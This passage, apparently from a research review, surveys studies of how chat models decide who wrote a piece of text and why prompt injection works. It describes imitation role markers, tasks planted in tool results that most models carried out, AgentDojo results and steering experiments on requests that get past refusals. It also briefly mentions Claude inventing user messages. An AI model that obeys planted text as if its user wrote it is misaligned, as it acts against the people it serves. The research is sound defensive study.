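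Edelman and colleagues see this as an example of a familiar problem, in which a network does well on inputs like those it trained on and fails on others. The rule it has wrongly learned is usually called a *shortcut*. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that is simpler than the intended one and agrees with it on every training input.

More training data sometimes helps a model give up a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule, which counts once, and the extra loss from using an imperfect rule, which adds up with every example. A learner should give up a shortcut only when its total extra loss exceeds the added length of a more complicated rule. They tested this by training networks to classify images of handwritten digits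 as above or below five, using either the digit's shape or its colour, which was an easier but less reliable cue. Across their experiments, the amount of data at which networks switched cues correlated at 0.976 with the amount the theory predicted.

Nobody has measured these description lengths for role tracking, but suppose that reading the markers took 1,000 more bits to describe than going by the wording, and saved 0.003 bits per message. Reading the markers would then give the shorter total description only after about 300,000 messages. Trusting only genuine markers saves no bits over trusting all of them, so more of the same data would never settle that choice.

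Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes some rules easier to learn, because the network has already learned part of what they require. They had useful rules in mind, but the same applies to shortcuts. A network that has spent 500 steps inferring speakers from unlabelled words has already learned most of the wording rule when chat tuning begins.

Small gains may not be the whole explanation. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a simple linear classifier with two cues. The first was always right, while the second was right in 90% of the training examples but had values ten times as large. The classifier could have reached zero loss using the first cue alone. It reached 100% accuracy in training, but when the second cue was right in only 10% of cases, its accuracy fell below 40%, worse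 than guessing. Gradient training can thus lead a classifier to rely on a cue with larger values even when another cue is perfect. A single marker in front of 32 words that hint at the speaker may be at a similar disadvantage, although a linear classifier is only a loose guide to a transformer.

The bound has limits when applied to real models. Users paste log files, code and other people's emails into their messages, so the wording often doesn't make clear who is speaking, and the tag should help prediction much more than it does in the toy model. That may be why large models do make some use of markers. The bound also covers only prediction loss, while developers train agents with rewards for completing tasks as well. If the training set includes tasks that an agent would fail by obeying the wrong source, the whole reward on those tasks could depend on identifying the source.

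### Asking larger models who said what

Edelman and colleagues then asked whether commercial and open models use similar mixtures of cues. In their test, "Who Said What", they give a model a finished conversation, pick a few words that appear in it exactly once, and ask it whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They compare the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer. The model does not have to carry out a task or weigh conflicting instructions.

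The test has two versions. The version for misleading content merges several consecutive messages from real conversations between users, assistants and tools into a single message, with no markers between them. The question is then about a part that originally came from a different role. The version for misleading structure fills all the messages with random web text, so that the wording gives no clue to the speaker, and adds imitation markers.

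Different versions misled different models. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely erred on misleading content but failed on imitation markers. GPT-5.4 erred more often on misleading content than on markers alone. Few models seemed to use the exact rule. This complicates Ye and colleagues' proposal that models infer the role from style, since some models evidently give more weight to layout.

The comparison between the two versions is rough. For imitation markers, Edelman and colleagues tried several styles on each model and kept the most effective one, which makes every model look as vulnerable to that cue as possible. The results also depended on how they worded the question. Models that did well on one version tended to do badly on the other, but Edelman and colleagues warn that this trade-off is probably weaker than it looks. They also don't claim that any model uses the same mixture of cues everywhere.

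In a separate check on two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the models' answers about who spoke matched how they acted. They named the wrong source for part of a tool result if and only if that part had misled them into acting on it. This did not hold when the tool result also included instructions for what to answer if asked about its source.

Nearly every model fails when wording and layout are both misleading. Edelman and colleagues built office and household tasks in which an agent reads one tool result and takes one action. They drew the user's task and a task planted in the tool result from the same pool, so the planted task was just as suitable for a user to ask. Without planted text, every model did the right thing more than 95% of the time. With it, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 carried out the planted task every time, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did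 so in over 98% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 72.5%.

Results were similar on AgentDojo, an established test environment for prompt injection, after accounting for tasks that a model would often not carry out for anyone. Claude Opus 5 completed 28.6% of the tasks when the user asked for them and 29.7% when the request was planted in a tool result. For the other five models, the planted request worked between 63% and 96% as often as the user's. In these tests, the planted text reached the model unaltered. Software that rewrites special characters in tool results can make imitation harder. With AgentDojo's standard version of this software, the method no longer worked on Opus 5, but it still worked on GPT-5.4 at 87% of the rate for real users.

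Other experiments also find that models differ in the cues they follow, although they measure which instruction a model follows, not which source it names. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. In some trials both instructions came from the user, and in others one came from the system and the other from the user. Moving an instruction into the system message raised compliance with that instruction by 45 percentage points in Gemma 4 31B and lowered it by 29 in Llama 3.1 8B. The move made almost no difference to Gemma 3 27B, whose chat template has no separate system role and adds the system's text to the user's message.

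Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, compared a genuine role with a typed label. They placed an operator's policy at the start of a conversation, either in the real system message (the developer message in OpenAI's gpt-oss models) or in user text labeled as the operator's policy. They ran 14 open models, most of them with reasoning both on and off. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, the typed label beat the genuine role every time, by between 6 and 49 percentage points. For Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning, the gap was 26 points. The models may have been more willing to follow something in a user message, so this does not show that they mistook the source. Still, in these tasks, a developer would have done better to put the policy in labeled user text than to rely on the system role.

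### Training against one cue at a time

The small model's results suggest that training a model to resist one kind of misleading cue either has no effect on its susceptibility to the other kind or increases it. Edelman and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-27B, which failed both versions of "Who Said What" completely. They fine-tuned one copy on examples of misleading content and another on examples of imitation markers. The final tests used tasks, question wordings and kinds of misleading text that appeared in neither copy's training data. The table shows how often each model named the right source.

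| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so 0% means the model followed the false cue every time. Each copy learned its own lesson perfectly, even for examples of a new kind, but learned almost nothing about the other lesson. The only transfer was the 36.2%, and it did not extend to imitations of Qwen's own markers.

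The copy trained on imitation markers could evidently tell false markers from genuine ones, even in styles it had never seen, which the toy networks never did. Yet when there were no false markers and only the wording was misleading, it was wrong every time. It may have learned that text surrounded by false markers belongs to a tool, while still judging all other text by its wording rather than its tag. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, had already asked whether training of this kind teaches models to tell roles apart or only to memorise known triggers.

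This experiment confirms the toy model's result that resistance to one cue does not bring resistance to the other. It could not confirm that training against misleading content makes a model *more* vulnerable to imitation markers, because the original Qwen model was already wrong about those every time. If anything, the trained copy was less vulnerable. Edelman and colleagues also did not train a copy on both kinds of examples at once. They think developers may well fix the particular attacks they describe by adding examples to the training data, but doubt that this would teach a model the exact rule.

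### The missing comparison

Every toy network began with the same pretraining, in which 90% of the conversations had no labels. No network in the main experiments or the appendices skipped this stage or had labels throughout, so the study cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of chat tuning.

The habit of judging the speaker by wording could come from pretraining or chat tuning. Pretraining gave the networks practice at inferring speakers from words alone, and chat tuning may have left that habit in place. But the information bound does not assume pretraining. During chat tuning the wording and the tag agree, so the tag adds little information even for a network that starts from random weights. Such a network might learn to rely on wording from chat tuning alone. Training the same small networks without the first stage, or with different proportions of labelled conversations,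 would show which account is right. If networks without pretraining relied on the tags, unlabelled text would be the main cause. If they still relied on the wording, cleaner chat data would not be enough, and developers would need conversations in which the wording and the tag disagree.

Large models offer one piece of indirect evidence. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in an assistant, user or system message and found that the internal representations of 13 of 25 open models set the assistant's version apart from the other two. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B showed no such difference, but Qwen3.8-27B, which has the same architecture, showed it in every layer. Something in the training must have changed, and Li and colleagues suggest that it was reinforcement learning on agent tasks, where a model does better if it keeps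 its own records apart from everything else. They did not compare one model before and after that training, and the pretraining data may also have changed.

Even Qwen3.8-27B seems to depend partly on an incidental cue, the empty reasoning block that its chat template puts before the assistant's earlier messages. With reasoning switched off, the model gave a 79% probability to having written a message in the assistant role. When Li and colleagues removed the empty block but kept the role tag, the probability fell to 10%.

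## What role probes find inside chat models

Most of the tests so far judge a model by what it writes. When a model obeys a sentence on a web page, it may have mistaken the sentence for its user's, or it may have recognized the source and obeyed anyway. The output can be the same in both cases, so researchers examine what the network computes while it reads.

At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. A *probe* is a small, separate classifier that a researcher trains to infer one fact from that list, such as whether the text is in French. It doesn't change the model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built *role probes*, which estimate the role a model assigns to each token, to find out whether that role depends on the tag or the writing. They call a mismatch between the tag and the model's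 own representation *role confusion*.

### Teaching a classifier the tag and nothing else

A role probe trained on chat transcripts, the obvious choice of data, would score very well but be useless for studying role confusion. In a transcript, text with a user tag also reads like a user's, and text with a reasoning tag reads like reasoning, so the probe could learn to recognise questions and requests and never use the tag. If it then classed a sentence in a tool result as user text, nobody could tell whether the model or the probe had confused the two roles. Tags and style also match in chat tuning, so the model itself could learn to identify roles by style instead of by tag.

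Ye and colleagues trained their probes on text whose wording gave no clue to its role. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and put every passage inside each of five kinds of tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The phrase "Beginners BBQ Class!", for example, appears identically under every role. They ran the model on all 1,250 sequences, discarded the activations of the tags and trained the probe on the rest. Any difference the probe found between two copies of a passage had to come from the tag's effect on the text inside it.

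The probe is a logistic regression. For a token with activations h, it computes a weighted sum for each role r and turns the sums into probabilities:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ)

Training sets the weights wᵣ and the constant bᵣ, and s runs over all the roles. The probability for the reasoning role is called the token's *CoTness*, after "chain of thought", and the matching scores for the other roles are Userness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness. Because the probe can only add up weighted numbers, it has little capacity to compute the role itself.

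A probe could also have identified the role from a token's position. Many chat templates put the reasoning in the assistant's message, before the answer, so a probe might have learned to measure a token's distance from the reasoning tag. The researchers therefore put random filler of varying length before the answers, and matching filler at the start of the sequences for the other roles.

They accepted a probe only if it could identify the tags around new web text and the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. A probe that responded only to the tag would pass both checks, so this selection did not predetermine the results that follow.

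### One conversation, three sets of tags

They looked most closely at OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and a short conversation about growing tomatoes. They gave the model the same words with the correct tags, then with no tags, then with everything inside user tags. The table shows the average score of each kind of text for its original role, measured at the model's middle layer.

| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user |
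|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages: Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's reasoning: CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Model's answers: Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

These scores didn't depend on tags alone. Inside user tags, the reasoning scored 2% as user text and the answers scored 1%. If only tags affected the scores, user tags should have made everything score as user text, and removing the tags should have reduced the scores to chance.

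The probe had learned only how a tag changes activations, so a reasoning style must change them in a very similar way. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has no separate features for "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning". Their measurements show only that the two overlap along the directions the probe reads. The model could still record the true tag along other directions, to which the probe gave little weight. A second probe, trained on chat text whose tags and style deliberately disagreed, could test this. If it recovered the true tag, the model would have the information but fail to use it, which would be easier to fix than missing information. The copy of Qwen3.5-27B that Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned against misleading content is encouraging because it learned to name the right source every time.

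### Four models and 200 conversations

The result from one chat about tomatoes could be due to chance, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test on 200 conversations and four models. They took the users' messages from two public collections and had each model write the replies, so that the "assistant" text was in that model's style. Then they put each whole conversation inside tool tags, as if it came from a web page.

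| Model | Userness of user text, in user tags | Userness of user text, in tool tags | Toolness of user text, in tool tags | Assistantness of assistant text, in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 90.4% |

User-style text inside tool tags still scored between 76% and 88% as user text. This held from the early layers onwards, and the tag's influence did not grow in the later ones.

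The table shows that the tags had some effect, though Ye and colleagues sometimes write as though the models ignored them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, changing the tag from user to tool cut the ratio of Userness to Toolness from about 20:1 to about 4:1, so the style still outweighed the tag.

These results apply when cues conflict. When tag and style agree, the same probes separate the roles cleanly. The results from four open models also can't be generalized to all models, since the "Who Said What" test found that models mix content and structural cues in different proportions. The method also requires roles that can be separated using a weighted sum. Ye and colleagues found a strong separation between user and assistant in every model they tried, but a usable reasoning role in fewer of them. The striking figures for reasoning come from gpt-oss-20b, where that role was unusually easy to separate.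 Ye and colleagues also regard Claude's invented user messages, like the ones Dwyer reported, as role confusion. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot probe Claude because Anthropic does not release its weights.

### System text that fades with distance

A system message tends to influence a model less as it gets longer, possibly because the model represents the later parts less and less as system text. In gpt-oss-20b, the Systemness measured by the probes falls as the token's position increases, even inside a genuine system message at the start of the conversation.

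To separate the effect of position from that of the tag, Ye and colleagues stripped the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens in. Ordinary chat at the start scored close to 100% as system text, while the real system message scored about 5%.

The probe's training data had no link between position and role, so the link must come from the model. It is a reasonable link to learn, because system messages nearly always come first and position therefore predicts the role almost as well as the tag does.

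In 160 prompts where the system and the user gave conflicting instructions, the ratio of Systemness to Userness before the reply also helped predict whose instruction the model would follow. Its AUC was 0.74. (This is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the model followed the user gets a more user-leaning score than one in which it followed the system, so 0.5 is guessing.) The AUC for prompt length was 0.59. The ratio is a useful improvement on length but leaves a good deal unexplained, and Ye and colleagues warn that system-prompt training differs a lot between models.

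### Which stage of training taught the cue

Charles Ye, commenting as charlescye, wrote that he suspects models inherit much of their role behaviour from pretraining. He argued that if a model has learned what a user sounds like before chat tuning begins, that will be hard to override with later training. He also thinks pretraining data now includes many chatbot transcripts, with the role markers left in as text to predict.

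The probes cannot settle this, because they were used only on fully trained models. But two of the results seem more likely to come from later training. Ordinary web pages have no system prompt, so a model is unlikely to learn from them that the opening of a text is system text. And the terse reasoning style of OpenAI's models, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the company's safety training, must have been rare on the web before such models existed. gpt-oss-20b probably learned to connect that style with the reasoning role late in training, when the style and the tag always appeared together.

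The web is full of user-style requests, so pretraining may well explain why a request in a tool result looks like a user's. For reasoning and system text, by contrast, chat tuning alone seems to be enough when the cues always agree, as the information bound in the toy language would predict. Probing one openly developed model at successive points in its later training would test this more directly.

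### From representation to obedience

In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the more strongly a model represented a piece of text as coming from a trusted role, the more often it obeyed that text. They took this measurement before the model wrote anything, so in principle a developer could use it as a warning.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found a similar association in two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They adapted the role probes to measure how system-like the model's representation of a document was, then tested how well this measure separated 2,000 documents containing planted instructions from 1,000 harmless ones. When the model followed the planted instructions, the AUC was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma. When it did not, the AUC was 0.63 on Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma, so the gap on Gemma is small.

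Gupta and Tembey caution that the obeyed and ignored instructions may also differ in wording, length or type. Their procedure added to these differences by replacing some failed attempts with strengthened versions that succeeded. These made up 234 of the 569 instructions that Gemma obeyed.

They also tested a method called Attention Tracker, which measures how far a model's attention shifts away from the task its user set. It picked out the obeyed instructions better than the role probe did, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with the probe's 0.89. The role score is thus one of several internal signs that accompany obedience.

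### A lever or a thermometer

Owain Mogford, whose job is testing AI systems by attacking them, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and posted the results on LessWrong. He found effects in the same direction as the originals, but his results did not match them closely. His best figure for the effect of style, about 87%, came from layer 8. At layer 12, which Ye and colleagues had used, he got about 67%.

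Mogford accepts that the probes measure something real but doubts that the model acts on it. A text's style might raise the role score while changing the model's behaviour by some other route. In that case, altering what the probes measure would not alter the behaviour.

To find out, he altered the activations without changing the text. He used 16 harmful requests, each in one version that usually got past the model's refusals and one that usually did not. His first method was *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction hardly changed the model's behaviour.

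Mogford withdrew his conclusion that the reasoning direction reflects the model's decision without influencing it, because a control showed that his steering test was uninformative. In the control, he steered along the difference between the activations for requests the model had complied with and those for requests it had refused, since this direction should change the outcome if any does. Steering towards compliance lowered the success rate of the usually refused versions from 25% to 19%. Steering towards refusal lowered the success rate of the usually successful versions from 75% to 62%. With 16 requests, those changes amount to one request and two. The control therefore didn't show that his method could change the decision at all, so the lack of an effect along the reasoning direction wasn't evidence for his conclusion.

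Next he tried *patching*, which copies activations from one run into another. Replacing the successful versions' activations with those of the unsuccessful ones cut the success rate from 75% to 25%. The part of this change along the probe's role directions was too small to have an effect alone, and when he amplified it, it worked no better than random directions amplified by the same amount. A random change as large as the full patch was also just as effective as the patch. Almost any sufficiently large change to the activations seems to stop the model complying.

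Two of his findings lean towards the thermometer account. About 95% of the difference in activations between the two versions lay outside the role directions, and the probe no longer predicted success when he compared only texts in the same style. Neither finding is strong evidence. Rewriting a passage changes its vocabulary, rhythm and sentence length, so most of the difference would lie outside the role directions under either account. And 16 requests in a single style leave little variation for a probe to predict.

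### Charles Ye's reply

In his reply, Ye agreed with much of this. He wrote that the probe's directions are downstream measurements of the model's role feature and don't drive it. His team had obtained some good steering results early on, then found that they weren't robust. But he argued that the causal claim was that role confusion causes models to obey the wrong text, and was never about the probe's directions. He defended that claim by comparison with *instrumental variables*, a method economists use when they cannot control a cause directly.

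Suppose a health service wants to know whether a vaccine prevents flu, but cannot make anyone take it. It sends reminder letters to a random half of households. If the letters raise vaccination by 20 percentage points and lower illness by 2, and if they affect illness only by getting people vaccinated, then vaccination lowers a person's risk by 2/20, or 10 points. In general,

effect of X on Y = (change in Y caused by Z) / (change in X caused by Z)

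where Z is the letter, X is vaccination and Y is illness.

In the agent experiment, Ye and colleagues kept a command's wording fixed and randomly varied the text around it. This changed both how user-like the model's representation of the command was and how often the model obeyed it. Obedience cannot have caused the representation, because the representation came first. A hidden factor might have caused both, but Ye replied that such a factor would have to vary with genuine role tags, respond to claims about who is speaking, and influence whether the model complies. He argued that anything meeting all three conditions would be the role itself or a component of it.

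The random variation shows that the surrounding text changes obedience, so Mogford's description of the predictive results as correlations is too dismissive for this experiment. The weak point is the word "only" in the condition on the letters, since a reminder letter might also prompt people to wash their hands. Similarly, the text around a command might make it stand out or look like something that calls for action, whoever wrote it.

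Ye essentially responds by counting such effects as part of what a role is. With that definition the argument holds, but it shows only that something real tags also influence helps drive obedience, not that the model misidentifies who wrote the text.

Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that held constant which role the surrounding text claimed. Each ten-point rise in Userness still went with about 1.8 times the odds of success, so the claimed role alone does not explain the link. But the same pattern could appear if commands that stand out more both score higher on Userness and succeed more often.

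Ye largely conceded Mogford's point that his experiment with writing style was hard to interpret because rewriting a text changes many things at once. Mogford showed that nobody had yet demonstrated that the probed direction drives behaviour, but he did not claim that it doesn't. The best evidence that obedience accompanies a mistake about the source comes from outside this exchange. Edelman and colleagues checked two open models and found that their answers about who spoke matched how they acted.

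A later LessWrong post, *steering role confusion*, argues that steering along a reasoning direction learned from tags is unlikely to do much. This fits the probe results, which show that tags have a weak effect compared with style. The post reports a steering technique that works, but it still treats finding a clean direction for reasoning style as an open problem, because comparing a model's reasoning with a paraphrase also picks up other differences.

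### An accurate probe can be a poor lever

The experiments by Balp-Straffon and colleagues on incompatible instructions provide context for Mogford's failed steering. They also used a probe, but it predicted whether the model would follow the system's instruction or the user's, rather than identifying the source of the text. The probe's input was the model's activations just before the reply.

The study concentrated on Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts, although models in the study followed at least 94% of the same instructions when nothing opposed them. The probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. The best figures for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b were 0.95 and 0.93.

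High accuracy is expected here, because a model about to write JSON must differ internally from one about to write prose. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier using only which instructions were in conflict, how they were phrased and which side gave each one. It reached 0.80 on Llama, so the activations added 17 points.

They conclude that Llama has an internal signal for resolving the conflict, so the lack of one does not explain its preference for the user. That is true, but a signal that predicts which side will win does not show that the model represented the system as the side that should win. An earlier study, *Who is In Charge?* (2025), found that a model detected conflicts between system and user but did not consistently favor the system. In that study, steering made the model follow instructions more readily, whether they came from the system or the user.

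Balp-Straffon and colleagues had more success with steering. They used three standard methods to find the direction that separates the two outcomes in Llama. All three separated them well, but the directions were nearly unrelated, with average cosine similarities of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They then steered the model on four kinds of conflict, in which it normally followed the system 13.2% of the time. The direction that separated the outcomes best raised this only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. An average of four directions, each learned from one kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0%. At a slightly lower strength, the averaged direction reached 39.5%, while none of the four did better than 26% alone.

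These figures exclude broken text because an automatic check can count it as a success. In one setting, the check credited the model with following the system 27.6% of the time, even though 98.3% of its output was repetition loops. Some of the remaining successes didn't follow the instruction either. When the system instruction was to write in the present tense, the steered model once avoided the past tense by writing in the future tense. In two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction, steering had almost no effect.

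So a probe can read a decision almost perfectly and still give a poor direction for changing it, which makes Mogford's null result with the role direction even less informative. The averaging method might be worth trying on roles, with a separate direction for each of several kinds of text. The researcher would also need to ask the steered model who wrote the passage. If steering changed whether the model obeyed but not its answer about the author, it would have altered the model's willingness to comply rather than its attribution of the text.

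## The same wrong claim under different role labels

Changing only the role label around a piece of text can change what a model does with it, even though the probe results might suggest that models barely use role tags. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, using mistakes in a model's own reasoning. Models often leave such mistakes uncorrected even when they would correct the same mistakes from someone else. Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much of that difference comes from the role label.

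### A false step and an instruction to audit

They had a model work through a problem, then inserted a false step into its reasoning, such as "5 × 16 = 96". They let the model continue for two turns and kept only the problems where it didn't correct the step. Then they told it to audit its reasoning, point out any wrong intermediate result and correct it before giving the final answer.

In the baseline, the model received only that instruction. In the other versions, it first received an exact second copy of the false step. The copy came as a user message, as the output of a calculator tool, or inside "memory" tags in a system message. The original stayed in the reasoning in every version. A separate model judged whether the reply identified the step as wrong.

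The study covered nine models and three kinds of problem: school arithmetic, newly generated puzzles about the order of five things, and multiple-choice ordering puzzles from an existing benchmark. It tested 12 combinations of model and problem type with 30 problems each, so each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points. The table shows, for eight of these combinations, how often the model named the error.

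| Model and problems | Audit only | User message | Calculator | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, new puzzles | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, new puzzles | 0.0% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
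| gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, arithmetic | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 83.3% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one label produced a statistically significant increase. The memory label worked best on most of the arithmetic, while a plain user message worked best on the new puzzles. Chen and colleagues suggest that a label works best when the text resembles what that source would normally contain, but they didn't test this.

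Reasoning models had less room to improve. gpt-oss-20b already named the error in 23 of 30 problems, and its best labels added five more, not a significant increase. In a smaller check, DeepSeek-R1 named the error in all 57 trials, with or without a second copy. Qwen3-30B was an exception, gaining 30 points from the memory label and nothing from the others.

### Right answers that never mention the error

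The score counts only replies that identify the false step and reject it. Models often recalculated and gave the right answer without mentioning the error, and those replies scored zero. In the baseline, Llama never identified the error in the arithmetic problems, but its final answer was right in 70% of them. Qwen2.5-72B identified the error in 16.7% of the problems and gave the right final answer in 76.7%.

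None of the labels significantly changed final accuracy in these two models. Llama's accuracy fell to 56.7% with the memory label, but with 30 problems that could be chance. The labels made the models report errors more often without clearly improving their arithmetic. The extra reports are still useful when an agent's operator needs a record of what went wrong.

Telling Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors did not have the same effect. It named the false step in only 3.3% of problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model can check the claim but has trouble treating part of its own reasoning as a separate thing to reject, a property they call *addressability*.

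### What the second copy contributes

Unlike the baseline, the labelled versions repeat the false step just before the audit instruction, so repetition, recency or emphasis might explain the gain. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran several more versions on Qwen2.5-72B's arithmetic problems.

| How the second copy appeared | Named the error |
|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% |
| Again inside the model's own reasoning | 23.3% |
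| In a system message, inside a meaningless tag, "xqzy" | 30.0% |
| In square brackets | 33.3% |
| After the prefix "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
| In XML-style tags with no role label | 40.0% |
| As a user message | 43.3% |
| As a calculator result | 43.3% |
| In a system message, tagged "retrieved" | 63.3% |
| In a system message, tagged "memory" | 70.0% |

Repeating the step inside the model's reasoning raised the rate by only two problems out of 30, so repetition and recency explain little of the effect here. Setting the copy apart from other text explains more, since brackets, a prefix or a bare XML wrapper raised the rate by 17 to 23 points without assigning the claim to anyone.

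Chen and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the role tag accounts for the remaining 30 points, from the XML wrapper to the memory label. The user and tool roles did only one problem better than the XML wrapper, and the system role with a meaningless tag did worse than brackets. The word "memory" seems to account for much of the last step, perhaps in combination with the system role. Small differences in the table also mean little, because when the team reran the audit-only and memory versions in another batch, the rates were 30% and 80% instead of 16.7% and 70%.

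Llama's results are better evidence that the role itself has an effect. The second copy of the wrong claim had its own message in the same place whether it came from the user or the calculator, but Llama named the error 60% of the time when it came from the user and 3.3% when it came from the calculator. Llama didn't simply trust the calculator, because 86.7% of its final answers were right. The chat template didn't drop the message either, as Gemma 3's did with tool results, because the calculator label had some effect on Llama's results on the ordering puzzles. The label also included the tool's name, so the role tag may not explain the whole difference.

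Laddha and colleagues found that message boundaries and roles have separate effects when instructions conflict. They put two incompatible instructions either in one user message or in two. When both were in one message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. Splitting them between two user messages cut that share by 20 to 61 percentage points. But when an operator's policy came last, the gpt-oss models followed it in about 88% of such replies if it was in a real developer message, and in 54% to 63% if the same labelled text was in a user message. The real role clearly helped in this case, unlike in the tool and file tasks where the policy came first.

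### One copy, in one turn or the other

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, avoided the duplicate altogether. A user asks for 1 + 1, and the false statement "The answer is 3" appears once, either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Tsui scored whether the model reached the right final answer and defined the *blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

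If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn and 20% in its own, its blind spot is 75%, because 20% is 75% lower than 80%. The average blind spot across 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

So the asymmetry doesn't depend on a second copy or on counting only the errors that the model names. But the two conditions differ in more than the speaker. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, whereas when it is in the model's own turn, the model is already partway through a reply and can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate role from position in the turn, and limits the claim to conversational role, not authorship.

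Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, even though the text remained in the assistant's turn. In two small models, "Wait" barely moved the activations along the direction that separates the user condition from the assistant condition, so a model can be made to correct itself without much change in how it represents the role. Steering along that direction also increased correction, so changing the representation can work too. When Tsui steered very strongly, Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote a new assistant header before correcting itself, as if it were answering a user message.

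The size of the blind spot depends on which errors are inserted. When Tsui took mistakes that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Tsui traces the blind spot to later training. In five widely used sets of instruction data, the median example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the median example contains 30 in one large set of reasoning data and 170 in another. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Chen and colleagues similarly suspect that chat tuning gives models much more practice at responding to other people's messages than to their own thoughts. If so, models learn this use of the tags mostly in chat tuning, which trains them much less on what to do with their own mistakes.

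### Whose claim a model accepts

Labels also affect whether a model adopts a false claim. Chen and colleagues took problems that a model had solved correctly and inserted a wrong step. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the error in its final answer 83.3% of the time when the step was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from the user, a tool or memory. The rate for memory rose to 70% when one added sentence told the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

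Some claims are harder for a model to check than a sum. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave models trivia questions with a note that began "According to the verified source" and endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. The same wrong answer from a user claiming to be an expert had less effect in most of the models. The note's wording named its source, much as the word "memory" did in the arithmetic test.

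Kumar and Chopra also found that the two kinds of endorsement rely on partly separate internal signals. Removing the "source" direction from Qwen3.5-27B's activations lowered agreement with the supposed source by 70 points and agreement with the user by 17. Removing the "user" direction lowered agreement with the source by 11 points and agreement with the user by 42.

*User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which Chen and colleagues cite, found that when a user and an assistant disagree about something, most instruction-tuned models trust the user's assertion over the assistant's. This is compatible with the arithmetic results, where models were readier to reject a claim if it came from a user, because a model can reject "5 × 16 = 96" by doing the sum. When two speakers disagree and the model has no independent way to check, it must favour one of them, and a preference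 for the user then determines which.

Post-training can change these preferences. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training and found that the post-trained models relied modestly more on documents relative to users.

### Keeping two speakers' information apart

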